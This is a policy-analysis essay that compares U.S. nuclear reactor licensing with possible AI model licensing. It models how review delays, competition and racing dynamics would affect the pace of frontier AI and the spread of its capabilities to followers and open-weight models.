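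The next round of applications gives better evidence about demand. By January 2017, according to the NRC's *New Reactors*, companies held combined licences for six sites: Fermi, Levy, South Texas, Summer, Vogtle and Lee. They started building at only two, Vogtle in Georgia and Summer in South Carolina. They didn't build at the other four, mostly because natural gas had become cheap and demand for electricity was flat.

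Licensing probably made reactors considerably more expensive and helped end projects that were already in trouble. But there is no good basis for blaming it for most of the collapse, and weak demand explains the timing better.

### The second plant of a design

In 2006 the NRC asked utilities that wanted the same reactor to coordinate their applications. One of them would file a reference application that described the design in full, and the others would copy it wherever their plants were identical. The NRC would decide each shared question once, so later applicants would have to address only what was different, such as the site.

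The main test was Westinghouse's AP1000, a water-cooled reactor that can cool itself for days without pumps or outside power. Vogtle took over as the reference plant in 2009. The owners of Vogtle and Summer both applied in March 2008 and received their licences within two months of each other in early 2012. Summer's owners avoided some of the work but saved little time, because they could not get a licence until the NRC had settled the questions about the shared design.

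Under the 2026 fee caps, an applicant pays up to $56.6 million for the certification, site permit and combined licence for the first plant of a design. A later applicant building a second plant of that design on another new site needs only the site permit and the licence, and pays up to $23 million, or 59% less.

Construction cost the first builders far more than the fees did. Vogtle's two reactors were supposed to cost $14 billion and ended up costing more than twice that, while Summer's owners abandoned theirs after spending nearly $10 billion, according to Beyond Nuclear's *New reactor licensing of U.S. commercial power reactors*. Beyond Nuclear campaigns against nuclear power, but neither figure is seriously disputed. The next American AP1000 could save money by starting with a finished design and suppliers who have made the parts before. That saving is unproven because nobody has completed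 that next reactor yet, and Eash-Gates and colleagues found that later plants of a design had tended to cost more than the first.

In September 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) let the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a government-owned utility, build the first American BWRX-300, a small reactor from GE Vernova Hitachi, the successor to General Electric's reactor business. According to World Nuclear News' *First construction permit issued for BWRX-300 SMR in the US* (2026), TVA said the permit would make things easier for later BWRX-300 applicants, but it also wants partners to share the costs of going first. Another company, Blue Energy, had already begun applying to build the same reactor in Texas.

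All these later applicants are customers of the same vendor. The reference rule helps the second utility that buys an AP1000, which makes the AP1000 easier to sell. It doesn't help a competing vendor, whose design still needs a full review. The BWRX-300 builds on the ESBWR, a larger General Electric design that the NRC had certified but nobody had built. In AI, a rule like this would mainly help a leader license variants of its own model. A follower would benefit only if the authority let it use findings from the leader's review, and the leader would probably claim those findings as trade secrets.

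A regulator can also share its findings with everyone, as the NRC has done with environmental reviews. Since May 2026, developers of any new reactor have been able to cite a general study of environmental effects instead of repeating the analysis. The study covers 119 issues and reaches a general conclusion on 100 of them, according to the National Law Review's *NRC’s Generic Environmental Impact Statement Streamlines Environmental Review for New Nuclear Projects* (2026). A developer still has to show that its plant fits the study's assumptions. This reuse reduces the fixed cost of licensing for both newcomers and established vendors.

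### What newcomers spent and how long they waited

NuScale, a company founded in 2007 to build small reactors, applied for design certification at the end of 2016. NRC staff finished their technical review in 2020, and the certification became final in early 2023. NuScale says it spent more than $500 million and two million hours of work preparing the application. The 2026 cap on certification fees would be only about 7% of that amount, so halving the NRC's hourly rate does little to reduce the largest cost, which is preparing the application.

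By the time the NRC certified NuScale's 50-megawatt reactor module, the company wanted to sell a 77-megawatt version, which needed a second approval. NuScale received that approval in 2025, after its first American customers had cancelled their project in late 2023 because of rising costs. A certificate that takes six years to get is of limited use to a company that is still improving its product, and AI developers change their models much faster than NuScale changed its reactor.

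Oklo, a Californian start-up, applied in 2020 for a combined licence to build a very small reactor in Idaho. The NRC rejected the application in January 2022, without finding the reactor unsafe, because Oklo had not supplied enough information about possible accidents and safety systems. Oklo was free to apply again. A newcomer with an unusual design can therefore be refused a licence because it has not proved the design safe, even if the design is not dangerous.

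Oklo has since obtained approvals from the Department of Energy, which can authorise certain test reactors under its Reactor Pilot Program. In June 2026 the department approved the preliminary safety analysis for Oklo's Idaho plant, while Oklo continued to seek an NRC licence for later commercial plants, according to World Nuclear News' *DOE approval milestone for Oklo reactor* (2026). In August the department also cleared a separate Oklo test reactor in Texas to load fuel and start up, according to Holloway's *DOE Authorisation Clears Oklo Groves Reactor for Fuel Loading and First Criticality* (2026). Oklo's relations with the NRC, which approved the basic safety criteria for its design in May, have also improved. That approval took less than half the usual time, according to an Oklo press release (2026).

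Most other newcomers have gone back to the older two-step route. At the advanced rate, the two steps together cost up to $20.7 million in fees, compared with $14.6 million for a combined licence, but a company can get a construction permit before it has finished the design. The table shows how long recent applicants waited for a construction permit.

| Plant | Vendor | Applied | Permit | Months |
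|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes, Tennessee (test reactor) | Kairos | autumn 2021 | December 2023 | about 26 |
| Hermes 2, Tennessee (two test reactors) | Kairos | July 2023 | November 2024 | 16 |
| Kemmerer, Wyoming | TerraPower | March 2024 | March 2026 | 24 |
| Long Mott, Texas | X-energy | March 2025 | November 2026 | 19 |
| Clinch River, Tennessee | GE Vernova Hitachi | May 2025 | September 2026 | 16 |

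Kairos, which uses molten salt as a coolant, saved ten months on its second review. Power Magazine's *A Historic First* reports that, according to the NRC, the Hermes 2 review took 60% less staff time than the first. The fee caps for a second plant fell by almost the same share, 59%, and in both cases the saving went to the company that had already been through a review.

Long Mott and Clinch River are the best comparison of a newcomer with an established vendor, because the NRC reviewed them at almost the same time. The chemical company Dow, X-energy's customer at Long Mott, waited about three months longer than TVA did at Clinch River. X-energy's reactor was the first of its type that the NRC had approved in nearly 60 years, and the first with a core made of fuel pebbles, according to World Nuclear News' *US issues landmark construction permit for Texas SMR plant* (2026). Dow's longer wait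 is consistent with the longer wait for the first medical device of a new kind. But TVA already had an early site permit, which may explain much of the difference.

Few start-ups have TerraPower's advantages. Bill Gates backs it, and the government has offered up to $2 billion towards its first plant. It spent years talking to the NRC before filing a 14,000-page application. It also designed the plant to need less federal review by separating the reactor from the heat-storage tanks and turbines. TerraPower's chief executive says this puts roughly two-thirds of the plant under Wyoming's authority rather than the NRC's.

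### Faster reviews after 2024

The NRC finished several of these reviews early. It planned to spend 27 months on TerraPower's application and needed 18. *Feds greenlight TerraPower nuclear construction in southwest Wyoming* (Tan, 2026) links the faster review to a 2024 law, the ADVANCE Act, which required the NRC to work more efficiently and led to the lower hourly rate for advanced reactors. By the end of November 2025, the agency had completed 30 of the 36 tasks it was tracking under the Act (Nuclear Innovation Alliance, 2025).

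In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to rewrite its rules and decide applications within fixed deadlines of 12 to 18 months. The fee caps are meant to enforce these deadlines. If a review runs over its cap and the applicant is not at fault, the NRC cannot charge the extra cost to the applicant or other licence holders. In June 2026 the NRC had not yet written the deadlines into its regulations, but the Clinch River review took 14 months from its formal start and the Long Mott review took 18.

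In March 2026, the NRC also adopted Part 53, a third licensing route that companies can choose instead of the older two. *Navigating Nuclear* (Campbell, 2026) explains that applicants propose their own measures of risk and show that their design meets them, rather than following detailed requirements. This should suit unusual reactors, since most of the old requirements were written for water-cooled ones. But applicants have to support their case with an analysis of everything that could go wrong and how likely it is, which may cost a small company as much as following the older rules.

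A larger rewrite of the NRC's rules is running late. The President's order gave the NRC 18 months to finish them, according to Mondaq's *Ordering The Reform Of The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (Trump EO Tracker)*. That put the deadline in November 2026. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* reports that the NRC proposed its main licensing overhaul in July, and that its chairman expected the commission to consider the final version around the end of the year or early in 2027.

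Another rule, from October 2026, lets companies reuse test results from reactors that the Energy or Defense Department has authorised. This could make Oklo's indirect route the faster one. Critics, including the Union of Concerned Scientists, fear that the rule will weaken independent review, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*. The NRC replies that it will still judge every application for itself, but it will have fewer experienced people to do so. One of its commissioners told Congress in May that the agency was losing its most senior staff. In November it also reduced the role of its independent safety advisers, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Issues Pathway for DOE-Tested Reactors, Radiant FONSI* (2026).

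It is too early to know whether the NRC has become more efficient or just less careful, because none of the newly permitted reactors is running. A quick permit also does not guarantee that a plant will be built. TerraPower is going ahead and hopes to open its plant in 2031, but TVA has not announced a construction date and Dow has not decided whether to build.

### Leaders that stopped advancing

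Licensing protected General Electric and Westinghouse from new competitors about as much as it could. For decades almost no companies entered the market, and two of their main rivals left. Yet neither company used its position to advance the industry. American utilities kept running reactors designed in the 1960s and 1970s, and TerraPower's permit was the first in more than 40 years for a commercial reactor not cooled by ordinary water.

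The established vendors kept designing reactors. Westinghouse had the AP1000 certified in 2006, long before anyone finished building one in the United States, and General Electric also had its ESBWR certified. But engineers learn a lot from building and running a reactor that they cannot learn from designing one, and without orders the vendors had little chance to gain that experience or recover what they had spent.

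The largest drug companies apparently gained from regulation after 1962, as competitors dropped out. Reactor vendors also lost competitors, but their customers stopped buying reactors. A licence that keeps out new entrants therefore helps the leading companies only if customers keep buying. Even if an AI licence entrenched OpenAI or Anthropic, the frontier might still advance more slowly.

Nuclear power does not show that licensing stops progress either, because demand was also weak. The followers entered under a licence in the 1960s, and newcomers are entering again now that demand for electricity from data centres and factories is rising. In both periods, demand seems to have mattered at least as much as the rules.

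### Where reactors differ from AI models

Every new reactor needs permission for its own site, and neighbours can object. An AI developer could serve the whole country after a single release approval. It would spread the cost of the licence over all its customers, and a leading developer would not have to wait, as a reactor vendor does, for a second utility to adopt its design.

Nuclear plants also take years to build. A delay partway through adds interest on the money already borrowed, and a rule change may force the builder to tear out finished work. A training run takes only weeks or months, so changing rules are likely to do much less damage in AI than they did to nuclear projects, unless officials stop a very large run halfway through.

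Most reactors go to utilities, which buy few of them, keep them for decades and dislike being the first to buy a new design. AI customers can try a new model in an afternoon and drop it the next week, so a newcomer that gets a licence has a better chance of winning customers than NuScale had with utilities.

Nuclear power and AI differ most in their exposure to foreign competition. The NRC would notice if a Chinese company tried to sell a reactor in the United States, so American vendors could go decades without improving their designs and still not lose their home market to an unlicensed rival. Leading AI developers could not stop improving their models without losing customers to unlicensed rivals, as long as anyone can download an open-weight model.

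## When a delayed leader means a slower frontier

An AI developer waiting for release approval, unlike a reactor vendor waiting for a licence, already has a finished product to learn from. So the frontier slows only if something delays work on the next model.

### A six-month calendar

Suppose that a leading developer takes six months to build each model and would start the next one straight away, and that an official review takes one month. The table shows the month each model reaches customers.

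| Model | No licence | Release approval | Training approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| Second | 12 | 13 | 14 |
| Third | 18 | 19 | 21 |
| Fourth | 24 | 25 | 28 |

Under release approval, the developer trains its second model while officials review the first. Each model is released a month late, but the interval between releases stays at six months.

The training-approval column assumes that the developer cannot apply until it has finished its previous model, because it needs those results to plan the next one. The cycle then takes seven months, so the delay grows by a month with each model. The developer completes 1.71 models a year instead of two, or 14% fewer.

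An unlicensed follower six months behind the leader would gain one month in total under release approval. Under training approval, it would catch up at the leader's sixth model, after three and a half years.

If training has to wait for the review, a review of r months reduces the yearly progress of a developer with a cycle of c months by a fraction r/(c + r). A two-month review would reduce progress by 25% for a developer with a six-month cycle. A one-month review would have the same effect on a developer with a three-month cycle, so a review of the same length slows developers more as their cycles get shorter.

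In June 2026, the White House began deciding which customers could have OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Andrew Curran wrote that the gap between the models laboratories had and the models the public could use would steadily widen. Zvi, who quotes him in *White House Will Ad Hoc Decide Who Can Individually Access GPT-5.6*, agreed that development would continue as before, but expected releases to lag by a fixed amount of time.

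If reviews do not get longer and models do not queue, licensing delays each release by the same amount without making releases less frequent, which supports Zvi's view. But an authority that took eight months to review each model, one at a time, would approve only one every eight months, however fast the developer trained them. And if progress speeds up, even a constant delay of one month widens the capability gap between the developer's newest models and those the public can use.

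### Why training approval might cost less than 14%

The 14% loss applies only if the developer gets nothing done while it waits. If it could apply for its next training run halfway through the current one, approval might cause no delay, but it would have to commit to a plan before knowing how the current model turned out. If the licence covered only large runs, the developer's staff could also prepare data and run small experiments while they waited. If that work later saved half a month, the loss would fall to about 8%.

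The developer also keeps receiving chips during a delay. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) cites Anthropic as reporting that it gets most of its computing power under multi-year commitments made well in advance. A month's wait would hardly affect those deliveries, so the delayed run could start with more computing power than it would have had on its original date.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, assumes that computing power doubles every six months whatever the developer does, and that quadrupling computing power doubles the speed of research. On those assumptions, a developer that stopped all research for a month before each of three models would finish the third after about 19.6 months, rather than the 21 months obtained by adding the three waits to an 18-month schedule. Its average pace would fall by about 8%.

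### What the next model needs from the last release

Release approval can also slow development if the next model depends on something the developer gets only by releasing the last one. The month-long review then lengthens the development cycle, much as training approval does.

Delaying a leader's releases can reduce its revenue. Anthropic's revenue rose fourteenfold over a year, or about 25% a month. If all of that growth came from new models, releasing every model a month late would leave revenue about 20% lower at any given date. The real loss would be smaller, because customers keep paying for older models and new customers sign up for them.

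A rich developer can also keep up its research without that revenue. Anthropic's roughly $131 billion on hand would pay for about eleven years of research computing at its early 2026 rate of spending. But that spending had grown about fivefold in a year, and at that growth rate the money would last less than two years. A follower with smaller reserves might have to cut its next training run after a single long delay. Investors who expected unpredictable reviews might also offer less, which could shrink a developer's research budget before it had lost any sales.

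Users also help the developer, since they find faults and uses that its own tests miss. If the developer trains its next model partly on what it learns from them, it loses some of that information each month it goes without users. Staged access and small outside trials can supply some of it. Employees can supply more, at least about the kinds of work they do themselves.

The review also takes up researchers' time. If a tenth of the research staff spent one month in every six answering officials' questions, the developer would lose a sixtieth of its research time, or less than 2%. The loss would matter more if officials needed the few people who best understood the model, because the next training run would need them too.

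These losses are probably small for a leader, mainly because it can use the unreleased model in its own research. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) counts coding and research agents among a developer's internal uses of computing power. It suggests comparing internal use with customer use as a sign of how far the developer has automated its research.

A release review might speed up research a little by freeing computing power that the new model's customers would have used. In Gan's model, a developer that raised the research share of its computing power from 50% to 60% during the review would do about 10% more research that month. But demand for the developer's older models might use up the spare capacity.

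All this depends on the licence not covering developers' internal use of their models. Anderljung and colleagues gave internal use as one reason to regulate models before release, and a licence that covered it would delay research as well as sales.

Zvi also points out that the first few weeks of a review add little delay, since preparing a launch takes that long anyway. For a well-funded leader, a one-month release review therefore probably slows research by a few per cent at most. Reviews lasting many months would slow it more, because the developer would use up its savings and go longer without users.

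### Whether a leader needs a close rival

A licence could also change the pace of the frontier indirectly, by reducing the number of followers. *Competition and Innovation* (Aghion, Bloom and colleagues, 2005) presents the best-known model of how rivals affect research.

Each industry in the model has two firms, which are either level or one step apart. When they are apart, the leader earns a profit of π and the follower earns nothing. When they are level, each earns (1 − Δ)π, where Δ measures competition and runs from ½, if they collude fully, to 1, if price cuts wipe out their profits. A firm that spends n²/2 on research advances at an average rate of n. The follower can also copy the leader for free, at an average rate of h.

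Each level firm then innovates at the rate n₀ = √(h² + 2Δπ) − h, which rises with competition. When competition is fierce, level firms earn so little that they try hard to get ahead of each other, which Aghion and colleagues call the escape-competition effect.

The lagging firm's research adds √(h² + n₀² + 2π) − h − n₀ to its rate of copying. This amount falls as competition increases, because catching up only brings the firm level with the leader, and fierce competition makes that position less profitable.

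The leader does no research while it is ahead, because if it advanced again, the follower would automatically copy its previous technology and remain one step behind.

The table shows an example with π = 0.5 and h = 0.3. The last column counts only advances of the frontier, which happen when one of two level firms pulls ahead.

| Competition (Δ) | Rate of each level firm | Rate of the firm behind, with copying | Time spent level | Frontier advances per period |
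|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.68 | 42% | 0.393 |
| 0.725 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 33% | 0.402 |
| 1 | 0.74 | 0.54 | 27% | 0.395 |

The frontier moves fastest at a moderate level of competition, so innovation plotted against competition forms an inverted U. In this example the curve is almost flat, with only about 2% between the best and worst rows. With other values, innovation can only rise or only fall as competition increases.

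To test the model, Aghion and colleagues counted the patents of 311 firms listed in London from 1973 to 1994, weighting each patent by how often later ones cited it. They treated thin profits as a sign of strong competition. Patenting was highest where profits, after the cost of capital, were about 5% of sales. The curve relating patenting to competition was steeper in industries whose firms were close in productivity.

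Innovation can itself change how competitive an industry is, so the study also used privatisations, the European single market and competition rulings to isolate changes in competition that innovation had not caused. The inverted U remained, but it was not statistically significant when the study measured innovation by research spending, for which it had much less data.

In this model, holding back the follower slows the frontier more than the flat curve suggests, because the follower has to catch up before the frontier can move again. In the middle row, if a licence halved the follower's catch-up rate and level firms tried no harder, the frontier would advance 40% more slowly. Level firms probably would try harder, since a lead would last longer. The 40% also depends on the assumption that a leader does no research while ahead, which is plainly untrue of OpenAI or Anthropic.

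Shapiro (2012) warns in *Competition and Innovation* against using such models to judge how many rivals an industry needs. In this literature, more competition usually means thinner margins or easier copying rather than more firms, so removing a follower can't be treated as a small move along the curve.

Shapiro would presume that innovation slows when two of the very few firms doing research in an area merge. His example is Genzyme and Novazyme, the only companies developing enzyme replacement treatments for Pompe disease, a rare genetic disorder. American regulators chose not to challenge their merger in 2004. A licence that drove out a close follower could be worse than a merger, since a merged company could at least keep both research teams.

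But Shapiro also accepts that firms innovate more when they can keep more of the benefit. With fewer imitators, an AI leader could charge more for each new model and might spend more on developing it.

### What a leader has to lose

Arrow (1962), in *Allocation of Resources for Invention*, gave a reason to expect the opposite. A monopolist gains less than a newcomer from inventing something better, because the invention replaces profits the monopolist already earns.

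Suppose a leader earns $10 billion a year from its current model and would earn $12 billion from a better one. Developing the better model would gain the leader $2 billion a year, while a newcomer that could take the whole market with the same model would gain $12 billion a year. Economists call the leader's weaker incentive the replacement effect.

Arrow had in mind a monopolist that nobody could challenge. He considered a temporary monopoly, which new firms could challenge with their own inventions, closer to competition. OpenAI and Anthropic are at most temporary monopolists, and a licence that kept followers out would move them towards the unchallengeable monopoly that worried Arrow.

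Richard Gilbert and David Newbery argued in 1982 that a monopolist may have more reason to innovate than a newcomer, if the newcomer could otherwise get there first. Gilbert (2006) explains the argument in *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*. Suppose that the leader earns $12 billion a year, and that a newcomer with the better model would earn $5 billion and cut the leader's profit to $3 billion. Winning the race is then worth $5 billion a year to the newcomer but $9 billion to the leader, so the leader outspends the newcomer and remains a monopolist.

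A licence that removed the newcomer would slow the leader under both Arrow's account and Gilbert and Newbery's, though economists usually treat the two as opposed. With no newcomer to pre-empt, the better model would again be worth only $2 billion a year to the leader.

Pre-emption also works only if the biggest spender is certain to win and can then shut others out, usually with a patent. But training an AI model first does not stop others from training a similar one.

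Salant's 1982 *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"* showed that pre-emption disappears if firms can sell their patents, because the more efficient inventor then always wins. Jennifer Reinganum's reply, *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly*, allowed for luck in research. Gilbert reports that the incumbent then invests less than its challenger if the invention makes the old technology obsolete. He adds that an incumbent may still invest more than twice as much as a newcomer if the old technology remains a close substitute.

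In some of the races Gilbert describes, the first firm to accumulate enough research is certain to win, so a leader far enough ahead can ignore its followers. When luck matters, a follower can still catch up. In simulations by Doraszelski that Gilbert cites, a leader may coast on its past research while a follower spends more to close the gap.

### Fewer racers and more caution

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes a race in which the winner may be fast because it has skimped on safety. Economists of innovation, by contrast, usually treat a faster frontier as a gain.

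Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, so e measures the enmity between teams.

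If every team knows the others' capabilities, the most capable team wins, and its safety depends on its lead over the runner-up. With a lead of g, it chooses a safety level of s = g/e, up to a maximum of 1. Any more caution would make it worthwhile for the runner-up to take risks to overtake it.

The leader's lead is usually smaller when more teams compete. If μ and e are both 1, the probability of disaster with n teams is 1 − 1/(n + 1), which is 83% for five teams and 67% for two. If no team knows anyone's capability, even its own, the probability is 1 − 1/n, which is 80% for five teams and 50% for two. These numbers only illustrate the model, since nobody has measured μ or e.

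The one exception is that more teams can make the race safer if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

A licensing requirement that removed the runner-up would usually let the leader be more careful. If the teams knew each other's capabilities, removing the third-place team would change nothing.

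Gan models a race of this kind over time, with three laboratories that each decide how much of their computing power to spend on research. A catastrophe at one would ruin all three, but each laboratory considers only its own share of the danger it adds by going faster.

In Gan's example, racing laboratories take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A shared rule on research spending would stretch this to 69 months. Gan assumed the 18 months and set the strength of competition so that the model would produce it. More laboratories make each one race harder. If only one slows to the pace under the shared rule, the others slow only partway to it, which is a problem for a licence that does not bind foreign developers.

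Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race omits much of what matters for licensing. The race ends once, with a single winner, whereas AI developers release a series of systems and learn from each. Teams in the model cannot invest in becoming more capable, so it cannot show whether the leader would do less research under licensing. The model also has no regulator to enforce a minimum level of safety, which is the purpose of a licence.

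The danger might also come from the firm that has lost its lead. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development, and falling behind made them more likely to choose unsafe development. Companies may behave differently, but if they don't, a leader that lost its place because of a review could become less careful with its next model.

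### Telling the models apart

The table shows what each model implies if a licence drives out a follower.

| Model | A close follower leaves | A distant follower leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Aghion and colleagues | The frontier slows because the leader has nobody to get away from | No immediate effect, but one fewer firm might catch up later |
| Arrow | The leader slows because its profits are safer | No effect, unless the follower could have overtaken the leader |
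| Gilbert and Newbery | The leader slows because it has nobody to pre-empt | No effect, unless the follower could have won the race |
| Armstrong and colleagues | The leader takes more care and gives up some speed | No effect if the teams know each other's capabilities |
| Gan | The remaining laboratories race less hard | The model has no distant followers |

All five imply that the frontier would slow if a close follower left. The main counterargument is that a leader with fewer imitators would earn more from each advance and so invest more.

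For now the effect would probably be small either way. Two or three developers are at the frontier, and each would still have a close rival even if a licence drove out every follower. The effect would be larger if only one leader remained, or if the licence stopped a follower that was about to take the lead.

Telling which economic model was right would take more evidence than a slowdown, and some of that evidence is measurable. If a leader spent a larger share of its revenue on research after a close follower left, that would support the argument about imitators, while a smaller share would point to Arrow or to Gilbert and Newbery. Arrow's explanation would fit best if the leader also held back finished AI models that would compete with its own best sellers. Gilbert and Newbery's pre-emption explanation would fit better if the leader had been spending heavily to keep out firms that did not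 yet have a competing AI model.

Armstrong and colleagues' model implies that a leader spends longer on safety tests when its lead widens. To check this, a regulator would have to separate the tests a developer chooses to run from those the licence requires. It would also have to allow for growth in computing power, which could speed up the leader even as its incentive to hurry weakened.

To help find out whether the licence has slowed development or only releases, the authority could record when each developer finishes training a model and when customers get it. If the gap between those dates grows but developers finish new models as often as before, only releases have slowed. The authority could also ask how each developer divides its computing power between research and serving customers. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* rates such data as moderately to highly feasible to collect, because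 developers probably track it closely already.

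## What happens to the spread of capabilities

A one-month release review may hardly slow the leading developer's research, but customers go without the new model for that month. How much they lose depends on how soon they can get similar capabilities from another developer, often at a lower price.

### Five routes from the frontier to everyone else

Followers can reproduce a capability with their own training runs once they know it is possible. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reports that Meta's open-weight Llama 3 405B took more than a year to match GPT-4. DeepSeek, in the paper's other example, released its reasoning model R1 only four months after OpenAI's o1-preview, though R1 did not fully catch up. Reviewing the leader's releases does little to stop this copying, while requiring followers to get a licence delays it directly.

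Distillation, or training on a stronger model's answers, is a shortcut. Toner (2026), in testimony to the Senate, cited Anthropic's report that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had used more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million interactions that looked like distillation. That is fewer than 700 per account on average, so limits on individual accounts might not have caught it. Distillers need access to the leader's model, so a review that delays its release also delays distillation. But many developers distil with permission. According to CNAS (2026), OpenAI offers business customers distillation tools, so strict limits on distillation could also hurt domestic start-ups.

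Once a developer publishes a model's weights, hosting companies can compete to offer it, which pushes its price towards the cost of computing. A licence can slow this spread of capabilities only before the weights are released. Prices also fall as followers catch up and smaller models improve. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match frontier models within a year.

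Capabilities can also spread when a leading developer gives more customers access to its model. Anthropic has offered Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, for defensive security work. Requiring a licence for each customer would slow this kind of spread most.

| Route | Licence on the leader | Licence on followers | Licence on customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduction | Little delay, unless followers need to study the released model | Delays it | Little effect |
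| Distillation | Delays its start by the length of the review | Delays release of the copy | Slows it if checks catch false accounts |
| Open-weight release | Delays it only if the leader publishes weights | Delays or prevents it | Hard to enforce on private hardware |
| Falling prices | Little effect on abilities already on sale | Slows them by reducing competition | Little direct effect |
| Wider access to the leader's model | Delays it by the length of the review | No direct effect | Delays it customer by customer |

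### How far behind the open-weight models are

Most measurements of spread compare open-weight models with closed ones, whose developers keep the weights private. Chinese companies make most of the leading open-weight models, so these measurements also show roughly how far China is behind the American leaders.

Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the frontier from January to May 2026. Epoch combines results from many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day, it takes the best open-weight model available and finds the last date on which the leading model was not significantly better. To allow for uncertainty, it recalculates the scores from random resamples of the benchmark results, and it counts the open-weight model as having caught up if that model scores higher in at least 5% of them. This is a generous test,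 and requiring the open-weight model to have the higher central estimate would increase the lag to six months.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models' hacking ability for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The models attempted 70 short tasks, with five tries at each, and longer attacks on simulated networks. One of these attacks has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

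GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, performed about as well on the short tasks as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. In the 32-step attack, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. DeepSeek's V4-Pro was five months behind on the short tasks. In the 32-step attack, it did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the frontier in hacking. AISI's overall estimate of four to seven months therefore seems to understate V4-Pro's lag.

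| Measurement | Models or period | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general capabilities | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, general capabilities | January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI, hacking | Open-weight models from January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, hacking | GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro, 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, reasoning about furniture assembly | September 2026 | about 7 months |
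| Epoch AI, hacking | GLM-5.3, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

AISI and Epoch AI measure the gap differently. Suppose a closed model comes out in January, a clearly better one follows in March, and an open-weight model matches the January model in June. AISI would count five months, from the January release to the June release. Epoch AI would count three, from the better model's release in March, and its figure would then grow each day until a stronger open-weight model came out. The rise from AISI's range to Epoch AI's latest hacking figure therefore does not show that the gap has widened.

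The true gap in general capabilities may be larger than four months. *How far behind are open models* finds that the gap is almost twice as large on private benchmarks as on public ones, possibly because open-weight developers tune their models more aggressively to the public tests. Epoch AI also notes that leading laboratories do not always release their best models. A release review would further shrink the measured gap while a finished model waited for approval, even if followers had made no progress.

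These figures are backward-looking, in the terms of scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, because they show how long ago the frontier was where the follower is now. Any estimate of how long the follower will take to reach today's frontier is a forecast. The Washington Post's *As China advances in AI, Trump faces a new test* reports that in July 2026 Rob Lee of the SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training centre, predicted that a Chinese open-weight model would match Mythos by the end of the year. AISI is more cautious, because Mythos Preview was an unusually large advance and AISI's earlier results do not show whether open-weight developers can repeat it.

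### A four-month lead under review

Suppose a leader finishes a model in month 0 and a follower finishes an equivalent one in month 4. Without a licensing requirement, each releases its model immediately. The table shows the effect of a one-month review.

| Case | Leader's release | Follower's release | Public lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | Month 0 | Month 4 | 4 months |
| Review of the leader only | Month 1 | Month 4 | 3 months |
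| Review of both | Month 1 | Month 5 | 4 months |
| Review of the leader only, with half the delay passed on | Month 1 | Month 4.5 | 3.5 months |
| Review of the leader only, with all the delay passed on | Month 1 | Month 5 | 4 months |

If the follower needs the leader's released model to finish its own, some of the leader's delay passes to the follower. The public lead is then L − (1 − a)r + f, where L is the original lead, r and f are the lengths of the leader's and follower's reviews, and a is the share of the leader's delay that passes to the follower.

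If only the leader needs approval and the follower works independently, customers waiting for a cheaper version still get it in month 4. Reviewing both developers restores the leader's four-month advantage, but those customers then wait until month 5. Protecting the leader's position and spreading its capabilities quickly are therefore different aims.

A longer review could erase the leader's public lead. If only the leader faces review, a follower draws level when r = L/(1 − a), where r is the length of the review, L is the leader's initial lead, and a is the share of the delay that the follower absorbs. With a four-month lead, an independent follower draws level if the review lasts four months, and a follower that absorbs half the delay draws level if it lasts eight. A follower that absorbs the whole delay never catches up this way.

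There is no good estimate of how much a delay in releasing leading models also delays followers. America First Policy Institute's *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* argues that the best Chinese models stay a few months behind because their developers repeatedly distil new American models. If so, delaying an American release would delay Chinese developers by much of the same time. But a steady lag is weak evidence for this, since followers with a steady supply of chips and published research could also stay about the same distance behind. Followers can also learn from an announcement that something works, without access to the model.

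White House science adviser Michael Kratsios has accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable to build Kimi K3. China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) has rejected American accusations of distillation as groundless.

The lead also gives security teams time to fix flaws before attackers can use a similar model without safeguards. Those teams have four months before an unlicensed follower releases its own model if the authority lets them use the leader's model during the review, and three months if they have to wait for approval.

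### Followers outside the licensing country

Critics of licensing argue that if American customers have to wait for American models, they will turn to foreign open-weight models and may not come back. Chinese open-weight models accounted for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, in the year to February 2026, against 36.5% for American ones. On OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many different models, Chinese models handled more than 45% of weekly volume by April. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, which reports these figures, attributes the Chinese models' popularity largely to price.

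Licensing cannot explain those shares, because the White House only began deciding who could use GPT-5.6 in June. The shares also leave out the many customers who buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. Anthropic's revenue was growing fast, so American leaders were not running out of customers.

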